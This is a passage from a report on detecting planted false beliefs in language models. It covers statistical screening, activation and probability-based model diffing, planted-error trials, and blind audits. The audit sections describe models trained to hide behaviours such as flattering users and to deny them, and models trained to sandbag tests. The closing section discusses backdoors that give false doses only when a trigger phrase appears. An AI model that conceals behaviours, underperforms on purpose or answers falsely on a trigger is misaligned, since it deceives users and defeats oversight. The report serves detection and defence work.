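Choosing a reference from another model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also judged statements with classifiers that read the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models' classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

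Another proposed check, which needs no answer key, is to ask each model about a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This check detects confusion better than it detects firm false beliefs, because a model that accepts an incorrect dose and rejects the correct one has not contradicted itself.

For claims in an inventory, the tester has an answer key and can detect a shared falsehood because both models answer incorrectly. For each claim, the tester should therefore report whether the suspect model is wrong, which matters for safety, and whether it is wrong more often than the reference model, which helps find the cause.

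### Separating real changes from chance

Suppose the suspect model answers 6 of 20 questions about a dose correctly, and its reference model answers 19 of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002. That is strong evidence in a single test, but dividing the 5% level by 10,000 tests gives a threshold of 0.000005, which a typical corrupted claim would not meet.

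False-discovery control is less strict. Instead of trying to avoid even one false alarm, it limits the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

then flags the first $i$ claims. If the tests are independent, at most a share $q$ of the flags will be false on average. With 50 corrupted claims, each with a p-value of 0.00002, and $q$ set at 10%, the threshold for the 50th claim is 0.0005, so all 50 pass easily. If only one claim is corrupted, its threshold is 0.00001 and it fails. The method therefore helps most when many claims have changed, and gives little help with a single false dose.

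*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of vocabulary in compressed models, used this method with $q$ at 5% for 436 comparisons between compressed models and their own baselines. It applied a stricter correction to nine tests specified in advance. A tester could likewise use this method for a broad search and the stricter correction for a short list of critical claims.

Extra reference models also add tests. Comparing four equally good models in pairs takes six tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false positive among them as about 26% if the tests are independent and 19% in a simulation. A tester should choose the main reference before seeing any answers.

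Two-stage screening makes a single corrupted claim easier to confirm. In the first stage, the tester asks the suspect model five questions about each claim and keeps the claims where it gets at least two wrong. Under the original assumptions, this keeps about 226 clean claims and 97% of the corrupted ones. In the second stage, the tester asks both models 20 new questions about each remaining claim. The correction now covers about 230 tests instead of 10,000, so the p-value of 0.00002 passes easily. The suspect answers about 55,000 questions in total, compared with 200,000 if the tester asked 20 questions about every claim.

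The second stage needs new questions. Some clean claims reached it because the model happened to do badly on the first five questions, and reusing those answers would count the same bad luck twice. The first stage also misses 3% of corrupted claims, so the most dangerous claims should get the full set of questions from the start.

The p-values still assume independent answers. With a second clean model, the tester can check the results by running the same procedure on the two clean models and counting the flagged claims. If it flags 30 claims, then 35 flags for the suspect model are weak evidence of corruption.

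### Finding changes that nobody listed

Questions about a fixed list of claims cannot reveal a change in a claim outside that list. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) similarly notes that evaluations in general test only what their designers anticipated. Model diffing instead compares two versions of a model directly to look for whatever has changed.

One approach compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on false facts. They ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences in activations. They translated the average into words, and also added it back to the fine-tuned model to exaggerate its effect on the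 model's writing. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", even though the web texts weren't about cooking.

An AI agent received activation results from each model and had to work out what the model had learned. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them, even with ten times as many exchanges. Naming the broad purpose is easier than finding the falsehood, since "baking advice" was enough for a model trained on wrong oven temperatures. Scoring at least four points out of five required specific details, and the agent with activation results did so for only 30% of the models.

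Another approach uses only the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) generate text from a combination of the two,

$$\log p(x) \propto (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(x),$$

which favours words that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose the tuned model gives a planted word a probability of 0.1 and an ordinary word 0.5, while the base model gives them 0.01 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the two words score $0.1^2/0.01 = 1$ and $0.5^2/0.5 = 0.5$. The planted word was five times less likely than the ordinary one and is now twice as likely.

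The researchers started each text with nothing or a single vague word such as "The", so they didn't need to guess the subject. They tested each of five false stories in four models. In 16 of the 20 cases, the method recovered an average of at least two specific planted details, such as numbers or names, across three gradings. Under the same strict grading, the activation method averaged 2.42 out of five.

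The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr Elena Rodriguez, described as a baking researcher, a drug regulator or an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her without anyone intending it, and had reused her across subjects. This is good evidence that a comparison can reveal something its designers never thought to look for.

Some reported differences between models are not real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, warns that comparison methods can wrongly identify a feature as unique to one of two models, and recommends treating such findings as hypotheses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its method isolated the change in all ten models it examined, while older methods did so in four to six. It calls the older methods' failures "false positives", but failing to find a real change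 is a false negative. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the new method would flag a harmless change.

Both successful demonstrations with false facts used narrowly fine-tuned models. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, most of the signal disappeared. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs using the same proportions, and many of those beliefs survived direct challenges. A belief can therefore be deep but hard to detect this way, although the two studies used models of different sizes.

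### Running a planted-error trial

Testers can find out how well any of these methods works by trying it on models with planted errors. In a planted-error trial, someone other than the testers corrupts chosen claims in some copies of a model and trains other copies on matched true text. The testers receive all the copies unlabeled and in random order. Before seeing the answers, they must name the copies they think are corrupted and the claims they think have changed.

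The test needs the clean copies, because testers who called every model corrupted would find all the corrupted ones. The clean copies should also have some harmless peculiarities, such as an unusual writing style, since ordinary fine-tuned models have them too. Otherwise the testers might learn to detect fine-tuning instead of planted errors.

The trial has to be fairly large. If testers find 18 of 20 corrupted models, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If they flag none of 20 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean models with none flagged. Using small models makes a trial of this size practical, but the results may not carry over to large ones.

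An overall detection rate can hide failures, just as a benchmark average can. Suppose testers detect all 40 models with absurd errors but only five of the 20 with believable ones. The overall rate is 75%, yet the test mostly fails on the errors that models are most likely to absorb. Testers should therefore report results separately by the number of corrupted claims, how plausible the claims are and how much harm they could do.

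Slocum and colleagues' false claims range from conceivable events to contradictions of basic science, so they can already serve as a scale of plausibility. Claims about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, need separate treatment. They don't replace something true that the model had learned, so they aren't corrupted knowledge in the strict sense.

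The harmfulness of planted errors is harder to vary safely. A model that gives lethal doses is dangerous if it leaks, so the organisers may prefer harmless errors of the same form. But developers often train models to be careful about medicine, which might make a false dose harder or easier to detect than a false oven temperature. Testing this requires including dangerous errors in the trial and keeping tight control over the models.

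Mistakes in running the trial can also distort its results. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

Several of these pitfalls apply here. Data leakage would occur if the testers had tuned their method on the falsehoods used in the trial. In a case study by Evertz and colleagues, leaking 20% of the test data into training raised a standard accuracy measure by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The list also includes errors in labels written by language models and sensitivity to small changes in wording.

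Model ambiguity is a particular problem when comparing models. One commercial name can cover several versions of a model, and an open model may be available in several compressed forms. A tester who compares a compressed suspect with an uncompressed reference could mistake the effects of compression for corruption. Testers should therefore record the exact version of every model. They should also limit their conclusions to models similar to those tested, since Evertz and colleagues list drawing conclusions from unrepresentative models as another pitfall.

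### Results of blind audits

No exercise described here required testers to find a narrow, dangerous falsehood in a model that might not contain one. The closest exercises involved other hidden changes, and their results are mixed.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

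The tools' success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Average success across tools was 51.3% when models were trained on documents describing the behaviour, which was the easiest case, and 22.2% when they were trained on example conversations and more strongly against confessing, which was the hardest. Researchers often plant false facts through documents too, so a trial that uses only that method may overstate how well a test works.

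Tools that worked well on their own often did little to help the investigator. In two thirds of the runs where a basic text-completion tool was available, the investigator never used it. A planted-error trial should therefore test the whole procedure, including the people or agents who interpret the results.

*AuditBench* gives no false-alarm rate because every model it tested had something to find. An earlier exercise it describes, in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, has the same limitation. A team that knows something is wrong can keep looking until it finds the problem, but a team checking an ordinary model has to decide when to stop.

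*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included clean models. One team trained two models to do worse on tests than they could, along with three benign models that had distracting habits. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. In a second phase, the testers could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Five models and one team are too few for a reliable error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the result shows how easily harmless habits can be mistaken for signs of underperformance.

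Access to the training data and the original model seems to help. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor both. With its best set of tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning at a 1% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of only five benign models. An outside tester would often lack both the training data and the original model.

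### Errors that a trial may not represent

Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones because researchers usually add them late in training, in concentrated form, and on a single subject, whereas a rumour in pretraining data appears among billions of unrelated sentences. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training in activation differences, and they warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are not realistic stand-ins for broader training. Trials can make planted errors more like real ones by mixing in ordinary text, planting some errors during pretraining, and using misinformation that people really wrote, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the bushfire posts.

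Because of this gap, a failure in a trial is more informative than a success. If a method misses concentrated, recently planted errors, it will almost certainly miss fainter ones. But a method that finds 95% of the planted errors may still find a much smaller share of real errors, so its score is best read as an upper estimate.

Many open models also lack a trusted reference model. Their developers may not have published earlier versions, and a published base model could itself contain the falsehood. The tester can still check listed claims against written sources, which is enough to find a dangerous answer but not to explain it. Most methods for finding unlisted changes do not work without a reference model.

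Errors that appear only in response to a trigger are even harder to detect. If a model gives a false dose only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, it may pass every ordinary question, however many are asked, and its answers will match those of a clean reference model. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably revealed every backdoor in their collection. A trial can at least measure how well a test detects such errors by giving some of its planted errors a trigger and reporting the detection rate for those models separately.
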